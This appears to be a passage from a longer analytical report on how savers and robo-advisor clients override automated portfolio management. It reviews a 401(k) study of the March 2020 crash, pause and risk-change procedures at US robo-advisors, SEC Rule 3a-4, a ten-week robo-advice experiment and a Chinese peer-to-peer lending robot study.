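*Portfolio Delegation and 401(k) Plan Participant Responses to COVID-19* (Blanchett, Finke and Reuter, 2020) compared the accounts of 617,376 savers in 531 plans on December 31, 2019 and March 31, 2020. Large US stocks fell about 20% over that quarter and were down more than 30% at one point. Blanchett was head of retirement research at Morningstar's investment management arm, which sells managed accounts to 401(k) plans, so his employer had an interest in the results.

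### Target-date funds, managed accounts and self-directed portfolios

The target-date investors in the study held one target-date fund and nothing else. Savers with a managed account had a robo-advisor that divided their money among the plan's funds and kept adjusting the mix. According to Morningstar (2025), the service customizes the portfolio using information from the saver or from the record-keeper, the company that administers the accounts. It can therefore use age, salary, balance and savings rate to customize a portfolio for someone who has never answered a questionnaire. Some savers had signed up for a managed account, while others were in one because it was their plan's default.

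Self-directed savers picked their own funds. A smaller group sent all new contributions to one target-date fund but also held money in other funds. Blanchett and colleagues count neither group as having delegated.

Outside managed accounts, the researchers counted a saver as making a change if she redirected her new contributions, added or dropped a fund, or moved money between funds she already had. The data don't record moves between existing funds, so the researchers inferred a move when a fund's balance differed by more than 10% from what its returns predicted.

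For managed accounts, the figure counts only leaving the service as a change, so it leaves out anyone who stayed but asked the service for less risk.

| Group | Savers | Made a change | Cut stocks by 5 points or more | Raised stocks by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed account by default | 43,282 | 1.28% | 0.72% | 0.34% |
| Managed account by choice | 21,909 | 1.73% | 0.95% | 0.45% |
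| One target-date fund only | 265,841 | 2.10% | 0.86% | 0.60% |
| Target-date fund plus other funds | 42,655 | 22.72% | 3.01% | 5.00% |
| Self-directed | 243,689 | 15.51% | 5.40% | 3.45% |

The rate was 2.0% for the three delegated groups together and 16.6% for the other two. During the quarter, 555 savers who were in a managed account by default left it, and about 270 of them cut their share of stocks by at least 20 percentage points.

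The 16.6% includes many changes that had little to do with fear. In the group with a target-date fund plus other funds, more people raised their share of stocks than cut it, and 1,582 ended the quarter with only a target-date fund, so they were delegating more. Among self-directed savers who made a change, more than 40% moved their share of stocks by less than five points. Some may have been rebalancing, which a robo-advisor or target-date fund does automatically. Under the study's method, restoring stocks to 75% of a portfolio after a 20% fall in stock prices would count as an increase of about four points.

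The researchers also had only two snapshots, so they would have missed anyone who left a managed account in early March and returned before the end of the month. They couldn't separate changes made during the crash from those made in the seven weeks before it.

### The Morningstar figures

Munnell (2021), *Few 401(k) participants changed portfolio allocation when market tanked*, is a column from Boston College's retirement research center which reports that 5.6% of 635,116 savers changed their allocation in the same quarter. It is not independent confirmation, because Munnell was summarizing Blanchett (2020), *Keep Your Distance*, a Morningstar draft that uses nearly the same data as the later paper. The dates match and the groups are almost the same size, with 43,821 savers in managed accounts by default in the draft and 43,282 in the later paper.

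The draft's overall rate is lower than the later paper's 8.7% because the draft counts only changes to where new contributions go. It would not count a saver who sold all her stock funds but left her contribution instructions unchanged. The draft's rate is 10.8% for self-directed savers and 2.4% for target-date investors. The target-date rate is slightly higher than in the later paper, but the draft's group includes people who also held other funds. The rates for managed accounts are the same in both versions, at 1.3% for savers enrolled by default and 1.8% for those who chose the service, because both versions count people who left it.

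The counting rule doesn't explain every difference between the draft and the later paper. The share of self-directed savers who redirected their contributions was 10.8% in the draft and 8.1% in the later paper. The later paper corrected for some cases in which an employer had replaced one fund with another, so the draft may have counted some employers' decisions as savers' own.

### Who made changes

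After accounting for other differences, Blanchett and colleagues found that savers with larger balances, higher salaries and higher contribution rates were more likely to make changes. The researchers treat these traits as signs of financial sophistication. Younger savers were more likely to make a change, but older savers were more likely to make a large change to their share of stocks. Men were slightly more likely than women to make large changes.

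In the Morningstar draft's regression, self-directed savers with at least $150,000 had about 35% higher odds of making a change than those with $20,000 to $50,000, which fits the later paper. The draft's text contradicts this result, saying that self-directed savers with the largest balances were the least likely to act. It also describes those who made changes as younger people with lower salaries and balances. The regression is less clear about salary, with more changes among both low and high earners.

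According to Blanchett, self-directed savers who made a change cut their share of stocks by about 9 percentage points on average, while people who left managed accounts cut theirs by 17. Savers with managed accounts made changes less often, however. The largest cuts came from older people with aggressive portfolios. Among self-directed savers who held at least 90% in stocks and made a change, those aged 60 to 64 cut that share by an average of 43 percentage points, compared with 10 for those in their late twenties.

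The draft also covers 15,985 people who joined a plan during the quarter. The share who accepted a professionally managed portfolio fell from about 86% to 82%, and among those aged 50 and over it fell from about 80% to less than 70%. Few people joined in late March and the statistical evidence is weak, but the drop suggests the crash affected people choosing a portfolio for the first time as well as those who already had one.

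### Returns at the end of March

Savers who made changes generally didn't do worse over the quarter. Blanchett and colleagues estimate that target-date investors who made changes earned 2.2 percentage points more than similar investors who didn't, and that the difference was 1.5 points among savers who hadn't delegated. People who left managed accounts earned 0.8 points less, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

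These estimates are weak evidence that the changes were wise. The researchers estimated returns from account balances, without knowing when anyone traded, and they didn't adjust for risk. The quarter also ended soon after the market's low point, when people who had sold stocks had avoided some of the fall but hadn't yet missed much of the recovery.

In a later report, Morningstar estimated that self-directed savers who changed their allocations earned about 7.5 percentage points less over the whole of 2020 than savers who rebalanced every quarter. Morningstar based the estimate on the average change in allocation, not on what each person earned. The figure comes from NAPA, a trade association for retirement-plan advisers, and the description of the comparison group comes from the investment writer Larry Swedroe's summary of the report.

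### Job loss and withdrawals

Withdrawals were much more closely related to losing a job than to how people invested. About 4% of employed savers left their jobs during the quarter. Of those, roughly one in five emptied their accounts and about 5% took out part of the money. Across all savers, 1.4% made a full withdrawal and 0.8% a partial one. The researchers inferred a partial withdrawal when a balance fell by more than half.

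Leaving a job is linked to full withdrawals partly because savers generally can't empty a 401(k) while they still work for the employer. But Blanchett and colleagues compared people who had just left their jobs with people who had left before the quarter began, who could also withdraw everything. Those who had just left were 19.5 percentage points more likely to do so. The type of portfolio made a difference of less than 0.3 percentage points to partial withdrawals. The data on the French withdrawals in March 2020 didn't show who had lost work, so the same comparison wasn't possible.

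The study can't distinguish layoffs from resignations, though the industry figures suggest layoffs mattered. In food services, 16.5% of savers left their jobs and 3.2% emptied their accounts, compared with 2.0% and 0.5% at utilities. A withdrawal also doesn't show that the saver needed cash, because she may have moved the money to another retirement account.

Job loss also made savers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to change their share of stocks by ten percentage points or more. The average chance of such a change was 3.6%. Some of these savers may have cut their risk because they expected to need the money soon, whatever they thought of the algorithm.

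### Whether delegation kept savers from acting

Target-date investors were 13.4 percentage points less likely than self-directed savers to make a change, partly because the groups differed in other ways. Self-directed savers were about five years older and had an average balance of $195,500, compared with $43,100 for target-date investors. When Blanchett and colleagues compared people within the same plan and accounted for age, salary, balance and other traits, the gap shrank to 9.8 points. They had no measure of interest in investing, which probably affects both whether people choose their own funds and how often they trade.

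Self-directed savers were also 1.5 percentage points more likely than target-date investors to cut their contributions, after the same kinds of adjustments. A target-date fund doesn't decide how much a saver contributes, so using one shouldn't directly affect whether she cuts her contributions. The difference suggests that self-directed savers were more active in general, and that some of the gap in portfolio changes would exist without delegation.

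Blanchett and colleagues argue that self-selection can't explain the low rates for managed accounts, because people placed in one by default were about as likely to stay as those who had chosen one. But remaining in the default group is also a kind of selection, since someone who wanted to run her own portfolio could have left before December 31, 2019, and the study would then count her as self-directed.

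The two groups may also have stayed for different reasons. About a quarter of the people placed in managed accounts by default no longer worked for the employer whose plan they were in, and some had probably stopped thinking about the account. Among people who had chosen a managed account, 10.8% cut their contributions during the quarter, the highest share of any group, but only 1.7% left the service. Some of those cuts may have followed the service's own savings advice, but they still suggest that this group was paying more attention than the default group. Its low quit rate is therefore better evidence of satisfaction.

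Calls to record-keepers also suggest that savers who delegated paid less attention. In another paper, Blanchett, Finke and a colleague found that self-directed savers were more likely than target-date or managed-account investors to call about early withdrawals, InvestmentNews reports. The article suggests that savers placed in a target-date fund by default were less likely to know they could take money out.

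It is also unclear whether managed accounts keep people invested better than target-date funds do. Blanchett and colleagues estimate that savers in managed accounts were 2.3 to 2.4 percentage points less likely to make a change than those in target-date funds, and suggest they may have trusted a customized portfolio more. But only 2.1% of target-date investors made any change, so the estimate can't apply to a typical target-date investor, because a drop that large would put the chance of a change below zero. When the researchers account for industry and the behavior of others in the plan, instead of comparing savers within each plan, the estimate for people in managed accounts by default drops to 0.3 points and is no longer statistically significant. The within-plan comparison is also problematic, because in a plan that defaults people into managed accounts, many target-date investors must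 have actively chosen their fund.

The difference could also come from how a portfolio looks on the screen. *What Helped Participants Stay the Course in 2020?*, Blanchett's study of 730,533 savers at another record-keeper, found that people placed by default in a professionally managed portfolio of several funds traded less than those in a single target-date fund. Blanchett suggests that savers can see the diversification in a list of eight or more funds, while a single fund looks like a "black box."

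A better test would compare everyone in plans that default people into managed accounts, including those who opt out, with everyone in similar plans without that default. This would keep the most active savers from dropping out of the managed-account group before the comparison starts.

### Looking for a normal quarter

Blanchett and colleagues have no data for a matching quarter without a crash, so their rates can't be used to calculate a crash ratio. The closest substitute is a survey of record-keepers by the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade association for US investment funds. It covers more than 30 million accounts in 401(k) and similar plans. *Defined Contribution Plan Participants’ Activities, First Quarter 2020* (Holden, Schrass and Chism, 2020) reports that 6.2% of savers changed how their balances were invested in that quarter, compared with 4.2% in the first quarter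 of 2019, a crash ratio of about 1.5. The share of savers making withdrawals rose less, from 1.4% to 1.8%, and a recent law that made hardship withdrawals easier may explain some of the increase.

In the first quarter of 2021, when stocks were rising slightly, 5.5% of savers changed their allocation, according to ICI (2021). Using that quarter as the baseline lowers the ratio to 1.1. Vanguard's figures give a higher ratio, about 1.7. Just over 5% of its retirement savers outside managed accounts changed their investments from January to April 2020, up from about 3% a year earlier, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) savers pull back on account trading*.

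These ratios mostly describe people who manage their own portfolios. In Blanchett and colleagues' sample, savers who hadn't delegated were 46% of the total but 88% of those who changed something. Delegated savers could therefore have reacted much more or much less strongly than average without changing the overall ratio much.

For managed accounts, the only available baseline is the rest of 2020. Morningstar's full-year report, as summarized by NAPA, gives quit rates of 2.8% for people in managed accounts by default and 3.1% for those who had chosen one. Without the first quarter's departures, each group's quit rate averaged about 0.5% a quarter over the rest of the year. The first-quarter rate was about 2.5 times as high for the default group and almost four times as high for those who had chosen a managed account. But the two reports use different samples, and the months after a crash aren't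 a normal period.

The time of year is a bigger problem. Holden and colleagues warn against comparing different parts of the year, because some people review their investments in January and then leave them alone. In the ICI survey, 4.2% of savers changed their allocation in the first quarter of 2019 and 8.3% did so over the whole year. The same subtraction gives a first-quarter rate about 3 times the average for the later quarters, in a year without a crash. Some of that difference arises because the annual figure counts savers who traded more than once only once. Even so, the ratios for managed accounts could mostly reflect the time of year. Checking this would require the number of savers who left managed accounts at the same record-keeper in the first quarter of 2019.

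## Pausing automatic rebalancing at US robo-advisors

The 401(k) study's count of changes in managed accounts would not include a client who paused rebalancing, because she would still be enrolled. Betterment has a procedure for pausing. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, Wealthfront and Vanguard Digital Advisor mostly offer other ways to step in, such as changing the risk level, some of which need days or longer to take full effect.

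### Pausing at Betterment

Betterment clients have to ask support to pause automatic rebalancing, but they can turn off auto-adjust themselves in their account settings, according to Betterment's *How do I turn auto-adjust on or off?* If Betterment added a rebalancing switch there, more clients would probably pause, even if their opinion of the algorithm stayed the same.

During a pause, Betterment still puts deposits and dividends into whatever is below target, and takes withdrawals first from whatever is above it. Stocks are usually below target after a crash, so a client who has paused rebalancing but keeps making deposits also keeps buying stocks. In the earlier example, a 30% fall in stocks left a client with $4,200 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds. If she then deposited $300 a month and prices stayed the same, all of it would go into stocks, and she would be back at her 60% target after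 six months.

Changing the target has the opposite problem, because a small change can cause a lot of trading. Even a one-point change makes Betterment rebalance the whole portfolio to the new target, whatever the tax cost, although the client sees an estimate of the tax first. The trades may also not be the ones she expected. Suppose she has $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, and stocks fall 10%. Stocks are now 57.4% of her portfolio, which is too small a drift to trigger a trade at Betterment's usual threshold. If she gets nervous and lowers her target from 60% to 58%, the algorithm will buy about $52 of stocks, because the new target is still above 57.4%.

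Rebalancing can also stop without the client asking. Betterment reserves the right to disable it when the company thinks this is in clients' interests, for example to manage taxes while a portfolio moves to a new strategy. A client can also block rebalancing by accident if she trades the same fund in a self-directed Betterment account. Betterment may skip a rebalancing trade because of the wash-sale rule, which stops US investors from deducting a loss if they buy the same security within 30 days of selling it. The client may never know that her own trade was the cause.

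### Changing the target or leaving

Schwab's *Portfolio Customization Tips* (2026) lists five ways to personalize an account, and pausing rebalancing isn't one of them. A client can exclude up to three ETFs, including ones she doesn't own yet. Schwab then sells any shares she has and buys an alternate ETF in the same asset class. She can't exclude both the original ETF and its alternate, so she can refuse a particular emerging-markets fund but can't avoid emerging markets unless she switches to Schwab's US-focused strategy.

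A Schwab client changes her risk level by retaking the questionnaire. If her situation hasn't changed but she thinks the algorithm got her risk level wrong, she has to give different answers about herself. Schwab's records could then show a change in her finances or risk tolerance that didn't happen.

Wealthfront's method is more direct. According to Wealthfront's *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account?*, the client presses a plus or minus button, confirms the new level, and drags a slider to acknowledge the change. Her holdings may take much longer to change. Wealthfront's *What happens when you change the allocation or risk score* explains that in taxable accounts the software avoids sales that would incur a lot of tax. It moves toward the new target with deposits and dividends, and by selling holdings that exceed their target share once they trade at a loss.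 A client with more than $5,000 can choose a faster transition, which may cost her more in tax.

After a crash, a long-standing client may wait longest for the software to reduce her risk. Stocks she bought years ago may still be worth more than she paid, so selling them would bring a tax bill. The software can sell sooner for someone who bought shortly before the crash, because her stocks are worth less than she paid.

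Vanguard gives Digital Advisor clients fewer ways to intervene while they stay enrolled. They can change their stated attitude to risk, choose among certain investment styles or exclude a company's stock. They may not place their own trades, and the client agreement (Vanguard, 2024) allows the company to reverse any they do place. The agreement's trading terms give clients no way to pause rebalancing, though Vanguard may halt trading at its discretion "for any reason."

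A client who wants to take over the trading therefore has to leave. She can normally do this on the website, but Vanguard (2024) reserves the right in its brochure to "test alternative methods to terminate," including making clients contact the company. Requiring a phone call would probably lower the quit rate even if clients were no more satisfied with the service. Leaving doesn't sell her investments. They stay as the algorithm left them until she changes them, so a frightened client who only quits is still exposed to the market.

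The table gives the companies' own estimates of how long some of these actions take. The Schwab figures come from Schwab's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

| Action | Service | Time it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Change risk in an individual retirement account | Wealthfront | Usually within one trading day |
| Change risk in a taxable account | Wealthfront | An "extended period" in some cases |
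| Change risk in a taxable account | Schwab | Some trades may wait because of the wash-sale rule |
| Withdraw more than the cash in the portfolio | Schwab | 4–6 business days |
| Withdraw cash | Vanguard | 2–4 business days |
| Close an account | Schwab | Up to 5 business days |
| Leave the service and regain the right to trade | Vanguard | Usually 1 business day, up to 4 if trades are pending |

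At Schwab, a client can withdraw the cash part of her portfolio right away. In the company's sample portfolios, cash ranges from 6.9% for an aggressive investor to 15% for a cautious retiree. With $10,000 invested, the aggressive investor could withdraw $690 immediately but would have to wait for more.

Some of these delays are likely to grow in a crash. According to Schwab's *Portfolio Management*, accounts normally rebalance a few times a year but may rebalance several times in a short period when markets are volatile. If a client lowers her risk soon after one of those trades, the wash-sale rule can delay part of the change. Vanguard also warns that clients who have asked to leave may see further trades before it releases their accounts.

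### What US law requires

The main US rule on what these clients must be able to do is SEC Rule 3a-4, adopted in 1997. When a company manages thousands of accounts in much the same way, the program resembles a mutual fund, and the company might have to register it as one under the Investment Company Act of 1940. Rule 3a-4 provides a safe harbor, so a company that meets its conditions doesn't have to register. The conditions aren't strictly compulsory, because a company may have other legal grounds for not registering.

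Under the rule, the company must manage each account according to that client's finances and goals. It must let her impose reasonable restrictions, such as naming securities it may not buy. At least once a year it must ask whether her circumstances or restrictions have changed, and every quarter it must remind her in writing that she can report changes. It must also send her quarterly statements and give her access to someone who knows about her account.

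The client must also keep the main rights of an owner, which Vanguard lists in its brochure. She can withdraw her securities or cash, vote on shareholder proposals, and receive notice of every trade. She can also take legal action against a company whose securities she holds without having to involve Vanguard or its other clients.

None of the rule's conditions requires a company to let clients pause rebalancing. A company can meet the condition on restrictions by letting clients exclude a few securities, and the rule explicitly does not require it to let them choose what to buy. Schwab's exclusion list and Vanguard's company-stock restriction both fit that condition. A client can therefore have all the rights the rule protects but be unable to stop a rebalancing trade without leaving the service.

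The yearly contact gives clients a regular chance to step in, but they can easily ignore it. If a Digital Advisor client doesn't respond, Vanguard assumes nothing has changed and carries on, although it reserves the right to remove the client from the service. When an employer has enrolled a saver in Digital Advisor, Vanguard treats staying enrolled as approval of the information the employer supplied and the strategy based on it, even if the saver has never looked at either.

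In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance on how robo-advisors could meet their existing legal duties. They suggested that companies warn clients that an algorithm might rebalance without regard to market conditions, or more often than clients expect. They also suggested that companies explain when they might override the algorithm themselves, for instance by halting trading in a stressed market. When a client chooses a different portfolio from the recommended one, the company could explain, perhaps in a pop-up box, why the recommendation might suit the client better. These suggestions could make clients' overrides better informed, but they don't give clients any new power to make them.

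### What companies reported in 2020

Betterment's help page and disclosure on rebalancing explain how to ask for a pause but don't give the number of clients who have done so. Betterment also gave no number in its comments to the press in the first days of the 2020 crash. In InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off* (2020), a Betterment communications manager said the company had seen more "dip buying," or buying after a fall, than any other reaction. She said some clients had moved toward cash or lower risk, but "nothing extreme." Betterment had also taken in more money than it paid out.

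These are a company's descriptions of its own clients, with no counts or denominators, so nobody can calculate a pause rate or a crash ratio from them. If 2% of clients had lowered their risk in a week, a spokesperson could reasonably have called that "nothing extreme," though it might have been many times the normal rate. Net inflows can also include money from new clients, as they did at the French robo-advisor. In the same article, Wealthfront commented only on new clients, describing their sign-ups as "through the roof high."

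The article came out on March 4, 2020, almost three weeks before US stocks reached their low. It covers only clients' reaction to the first bad week, and some who left their accounts alone then may have intervened later. That week is also poor evidence of what clients did during the long decline of 2022 or the sudden fall of April 2025.

Betterment said most of its callers were asking about tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce a tax bill and buying similar ones. At Yomoni in France, many callers wanted a more cautious portfolio. The two groups of clients may have felt differently about the crash, but Betterment's callers also had a tax reason to phone, and the companies may have been describing different weeks.

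Clients who paused in that first week might not have stopped many trades. Backend Benchmarking, a research firm that opens its own accounts at robo-advisors, saw few rebalancing trades. David Goldstone, its head of research, suggested that managers might be waiting for volatility to die down. Alternatively, many portfolios may not have drifted far enough. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 11.5% that week, and stocks have to fall by about 12% for a portfolio with 60% stocks to reach Betterment's usual rebalancing threshold.

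The article also quotes Goldstone as saying that in a falling market he would expect rebalancing to sell stocks and buy bonds. This is backwards, since rebalancing after stocks fall normally means buying them.

### Trading halts and website failures

Robo-advisors sometimes suspend trading on their own initiative. In the best-known case, Betterment suspended trading for about two and a half hours after the US market opened on June 24, 2016, the morning after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Its clients couldn't sell until the suspension ended, while investors with ordinary brokerage accounts could sell as soon as the market opened.

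A halt like this can be good for clients, because the gap between buying and selling prices often widens in a turbulent market opening and waiting may get them a better price. But the company decides for all clients at once, including those who would rather accept a bad price than wait. Betterment can still make similar decisions under its right to postpone rebalancing, as can Vanguard, which may stop trading if it believes that continuing would put a portfolio at undue risk.

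A website failure also takes away control, by preventing clients from submitting a request at all. InvestmentNews reports that Betterment's and Wealthfront's services both crashed in February 2018 on a day when the S&P 500 fell 4.1%. The article doesn't specify how long the failures lasted or which functions stopped working. Both services stayed online during the last week of February 2020, when some popular brokerage platforms didn't. A notice on a Schwab client site still warns that electronic access may be limited or unavailable when demand is high or markets are volatile.

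### Attempts that leave no override

A count of completed overrides leaves out clients who can't log in and give up, as well as requests that stall after the company receives them. Betterment's Tax Coordination feature, for example, manages taxable and retirement accounts together to reduce tax. According to the company's *How do I disable Tax Coordination?*, a client who wants to turn it off first sends a request to support. Staff then contact her to explain the possible tax consequences, and they make the change only if she replies. The feature stays on if she decides against the change after reading the explanation or misses the message.

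Companies also discourage some overrides. Wealthfront lists market performance among the bad reasons for changing a risk score, and Schwab warns that a client who turns cautious after a market fall may miss some of the early recovery. A client who reads this reasonable advice and changes her mind has still used her judgment, unlike one who was stopped by a website outage. A good record of attempted overrides would have to distinguish the two.

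Missing attempts distort the crash ratio if they are more common in a crash than in normal times:

observed crash ratio = crash ratio for attempts × (share completed in the crash ÷ share completed in normal times)

Suppose 0.5% of clients try to lower their risk in a normal month and 3% try in a crash month, a sixfold rise. If 90% of attempts succeed in the normal month but only 60% in the crash month, the completed rates are 0.45% and 1.8%, so the observed rise is only fourfold. If the same share of attempts failed in both months, the observed rise would still be sixfold, although both rates would understate how many clients tried.

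Delays can make overrides appear in the wrong month. Schwab had up to five business days to close an account, so a client who asked on Friday, March 27, 2020, could have had her account closed as late as April 3. A researcher using completion dates would count her in April and might conclude that she had stayed through the worst month. The problem is bigger for researchers who infer risk changes from portfolios. At Wealthfront, a client could lower her risk level in March and still hold most of her old stocks months later, because the software was avoiding a tax bill.

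## Whether overriding helps: a ten-week experiment and two field studies

A provider's records may show that a client lowered her risk level in March, but not how she would have done if she had left it alone. An experiment gets closer to an answer, because researchers can give similar people different versions of a robo-advisor and compare the results. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) ran such an experiment over ten weeks in 2022, reported in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*. They gave two groups the same advice but carried it out by default for only one, a comparison missing from the Indian study.

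### Three versions of the same market

The researchers invited 1,000 people from the UK to a short first part, in which each person chose one of five small lotteries. Of these, 742 then joined a ten-week market. Each started with £50 of experimental money and could choose a new allocation once a week. At the end, the researchers picked 100 participants at random and paid them the value of their portfolios, which averaged £20.38. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance.

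In the first group, 256 people invested without a robot. Another 242 received a weekly recommendation based on their lottery choice, but had to enter it themselves. For the remaining 244, the robot calculated its recommendation the same way and carried it out every week unless they overruled it. People in the first two groups started with everything in cash, and their holdings carried over from the previous week if they did nothing. All three groups got weekly reminders.

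Each week, a random draw picked one of three equally likely states. The table gives the value of £10 a week later.

| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average | Weeks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cash) | £9.00 | £9.00 | £9.00 | £9.00 | 1–10 |
| B | £28.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 | £10.00 | 1–10 |
| C | £1.00 | £28.00 | £1.00 | £10.00 | 4–10 |
| D | £12.00 | £12.00 | £3.60 | £9.20 | 7–10 |

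In this market, cash lost 10% a week and even the best assets only broke even on average. Putting £5 each into B and C pays £14.50 in the first two states and £1 in the third. The average is still £10, but the investor loses in one state instead of two, so anyone who dislikes risk should hold equal amounts of B and C.

Buying asset D is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less, because a mix of 40% cash, 30% B and 30% C pays more in every state. D looks attractive because it gains in two of the three states, but the mix pays £12.30 in those states and £4.20 in the other.

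### How often participants overruled the robot

In about 10% of weeks, people with the default robot overruled it and moved to a worse portfolio. The full override rate was probably higher, because this figure excludes overrides that improved the portfolio. Lambrecht and colleagues compare each new portfolio with the one left by the previous week's returns, so an override that improved on the old portfolio counts as a success even if the robot's choice was better.

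Website visits give another estimate. In the last week, 56% of this group visited the site. Overall, roughly 34% of those who visited changed the robot's choice, while the rest only checked their portfolio or confirmed the choice. If those shares also held in the last week, about 19% of the group overruled the robot then. These weekly rates are far above the monthly quit rate of roughly 0.4% at Vanguard's hybrid service. But overriding in the experiment only meant entering new numbers, participants got a reminder every week, and most were playing with money they would never receive.

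Participants with the default robot moved further from its recommendation after a week in which every risky asset lost money. The researchers measured the distance by squaring the gap in each asset's share and adding up the squares. Among people who visited the site, the average distance was about 0.09, equivalent to moving 21% of the portfolio from one asset to another. A week of losses added about 0.05, raising the equivalent to 26%. People who only received advice showed no clear reaction. This analysis wasn't part of the registered plan, so it needs repeating.

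Each week's draw was independent and participants knew the odds, so their reaction to a loss wasn't based on new information about the assets. Deviations also grew once asset D became available. One participant emailed the researchers to say that D was clearly the most attractive asset and that the robot would be overruled "unless it changes its tune."

### What default implementation added

| Result | No robot | Advice only | Default implementation |
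|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss compared with the ideal portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Rebalanced in the right direction, weeks 2–10 | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced B and C correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Held only cash in week 10 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Visited the site in week 10 | 35.9% | 42.4% | 55.8% |

People with the default robot ended up £7.45 better off than those without a robot. Advice alone accounted for £4.63 of the gain, and carrying it out by default added £2.82, which was 5.6% of the starting money. The approval step therefore cost people money in this experiment. By contrast, automatic trading would have added only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year for the French savers who could ignore rebalancing alerts.

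The cost of inaction depends heavily on the market. In the experiment, one draw could multiply a holding by 2.8 or wipe out 90% of it, so portfolios moved far from their targets within a week. Lambrecht and colleagues warn against treating their figures as predictions for real markets.

Participants also had little reason to make an effort. Only 100 of the 742 were paid for their portfolios, so the £2.82 was worth about 38 pence to each of them before the draw. Ignoring ten weeks of emails to save the trouble may have been reasonable. With a pension at stake, more people might have acted on the advice, and the default would then have mattered less.

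People in the default-robot group visited more often than either of the other groups. But the experiment lasted only ten weeks and included regular reminders, so it is a poor guide to how often people would look over ten years.

The cash figures are the most striking in the table and the easiest to misread. The 0.4% is one person. Anyone in the default group who didn't visit the site automatically got the robot's portfolio, which included at least a small risky holding for every participant. In the other two groups, anyone who had moved entirely into cash stayed there unless they changed their allocation. For cautious participants, the difference between the robot's portfolio and all cash was also small, because the robot kept about 90% of their money in cash.

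### Why the robot was right by construction

The losses in the table are differences in certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum a person would find as good as a gamble. Suppose the robot puts 89% of a cautious participant's money in cash and splits the rest between B and C. Each pound becomes 96 pence in two states and 81 pence in the third, or 91 pence on average. Because she dislikes the risk, the formula puts her certainty equivalent at 90.5 pence, only slightly more than the 90 pence she would get from cash alone.

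The researchers multiply the weekly values together to get a loss for the whole ten weeks:

loss = £50 × (R₁ × R₂ × … × R₁₀ − P₁ × P₂ × … × P₁₀)

where R is the certainty equivalent, per pound, of the robot's portfolio in a given week and P is that of the portfolio the participant actually held. If she always follows the robot, the two products are equal and her loss is zero.

The calculation uses a value for the participant's risk aversion, γ, which the researchers take from her lottery choice. The robot uses the same γ to pick her portfolio, so no override can score better than following the robot, however good her reasons. Lambrecht and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the surprise was the size of the benefit.

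The lotteries and the resulting portfolios are below. The last column follows from the asset returns and the loss formula.

| Lottery chosen (even odds) | γ | Robot's cash share, weeks 4–10 | Loss from holding only cash for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95p for certain | 3 | 93% | £0.50 |
| 80p or £1.13 | 2 | 89% | £0.80 |
| 70p or £1.30 | 0.8 | 76% | £2.10 |
| 40p or £1.80 | 0.2 | 19% | £8.40 |
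| 5p or £2.08 | 0 | 0% | £32.60 |

For everyone except those who chose the riskiest lottery, holding only cash for the whole experiment would have cost less than the £10 that the average person without a robot lost. Cautious people stood to lose much more by taking too much risk than by retreating to cash. A participant with γ = 2 who put half her money into B for one of the first three weeks, and otherwise followed the robot, would lose about £4.90. The fall in all-cash portfolios therefore probably explains little of the robot's benefit to cautious participants.

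A single choice between lotteries worth a pound or so also measures someone's attitude to risk only roughly. Suppose a participant picks the 70p-or-£1.30 lottery without much thought, but is really as cautious as the people who chose the one above it. The robot keeps 76% of her money in cash, which she finds uncomfortable, so she raises it to 89%. By her real preferences, she gains about 1 penny per pound every week, but the study would record a loss of 0.4 pence.

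The formula also assumes that people want the same percentage split whether they have £50 or £10 left. If a participant became more careful after losing most of her money, the researchers would count her change as an error. Some of the reaction to bad draws could be this kind of added caution.

Two of the results don't depend on γ. Nobody should buy D, and nobody who dislikes risk should hold unequal amounts of B and C. Robots improved both results a lot, so they prevented some real mistakes. Default implementation improved the balance between B and C much more than advice alone did, but advice alone worked about as well for D. The experiment can't settle whether the remaining £2.55 loss in the default group came from bad decisions or from participants correcting the robot's estimate of their risk tolerance.

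### Peer-to-peer lenders who adjusted their use of a robot

In peer-to-peer lending, people lend directly to other people through a website and lose money if the borrower defaults. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied 4,374 randomly chosen lenders on a large Chinese platform from January 2015 to June 2016. In April 2015, the platform added a free robot that estimated each loan's chance of default, then picked and funded loans to suit the lender. Lenders set their risk preference and the amount to invest, and could turn the robot on or off at any time. About 63% of them used it at least once.

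The researchers measured use of the robot as its share of the loans a lender funded each month. They didn't observe how often she switched it off, so a drop in that share could also mean that she left it running and picked more loans by hand.

Lenders used the robot less when more of its loans had defaulted in the previous month, and used it more when more of their own picks had defaulted. The previous month's rate of return had no clear effect, and neither did robot defaults from two months earlier. Ge and colleagues call this a recency effect, meaning that people give too much weight to what has just happened.

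The reaction was small, however. Doubling the number of robot defaults lowered the robot's share by about one percentage point, while doubling the number of defaults on the lender's own picks raised it by about two. The paper states that a 1% rise in robot defaults cut use by 1.4%, but that is a misreading of the regression, which uses the logarithm of defaults.

Lenders whose robot share varied more from month to month earned less, whether they mostly raised or lowered it. The researchers estimate that for a lender with 350,000 renminbi invested, a 10% increase in their measure of variation was associated with a loss of about 235 renminbi a year, or 0.07% of the investment.

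At most, the study by Ge and colleagues shows that switching back and forth between using the robot and picking loans oneself goes with lower returns. It doesn't support very well their conclusion that it seems better to let the algorithm do the work. Lenders who relied more on the robot also earned less. In the monthly data, a robot share ten percentage points higher went with a return about 1.6 percentage points a year lower, even after the researchers accounted for the interest rates and lengths of the loans. And a lender's robot share stays constant whether she always uses the robot or always picks her own loans.

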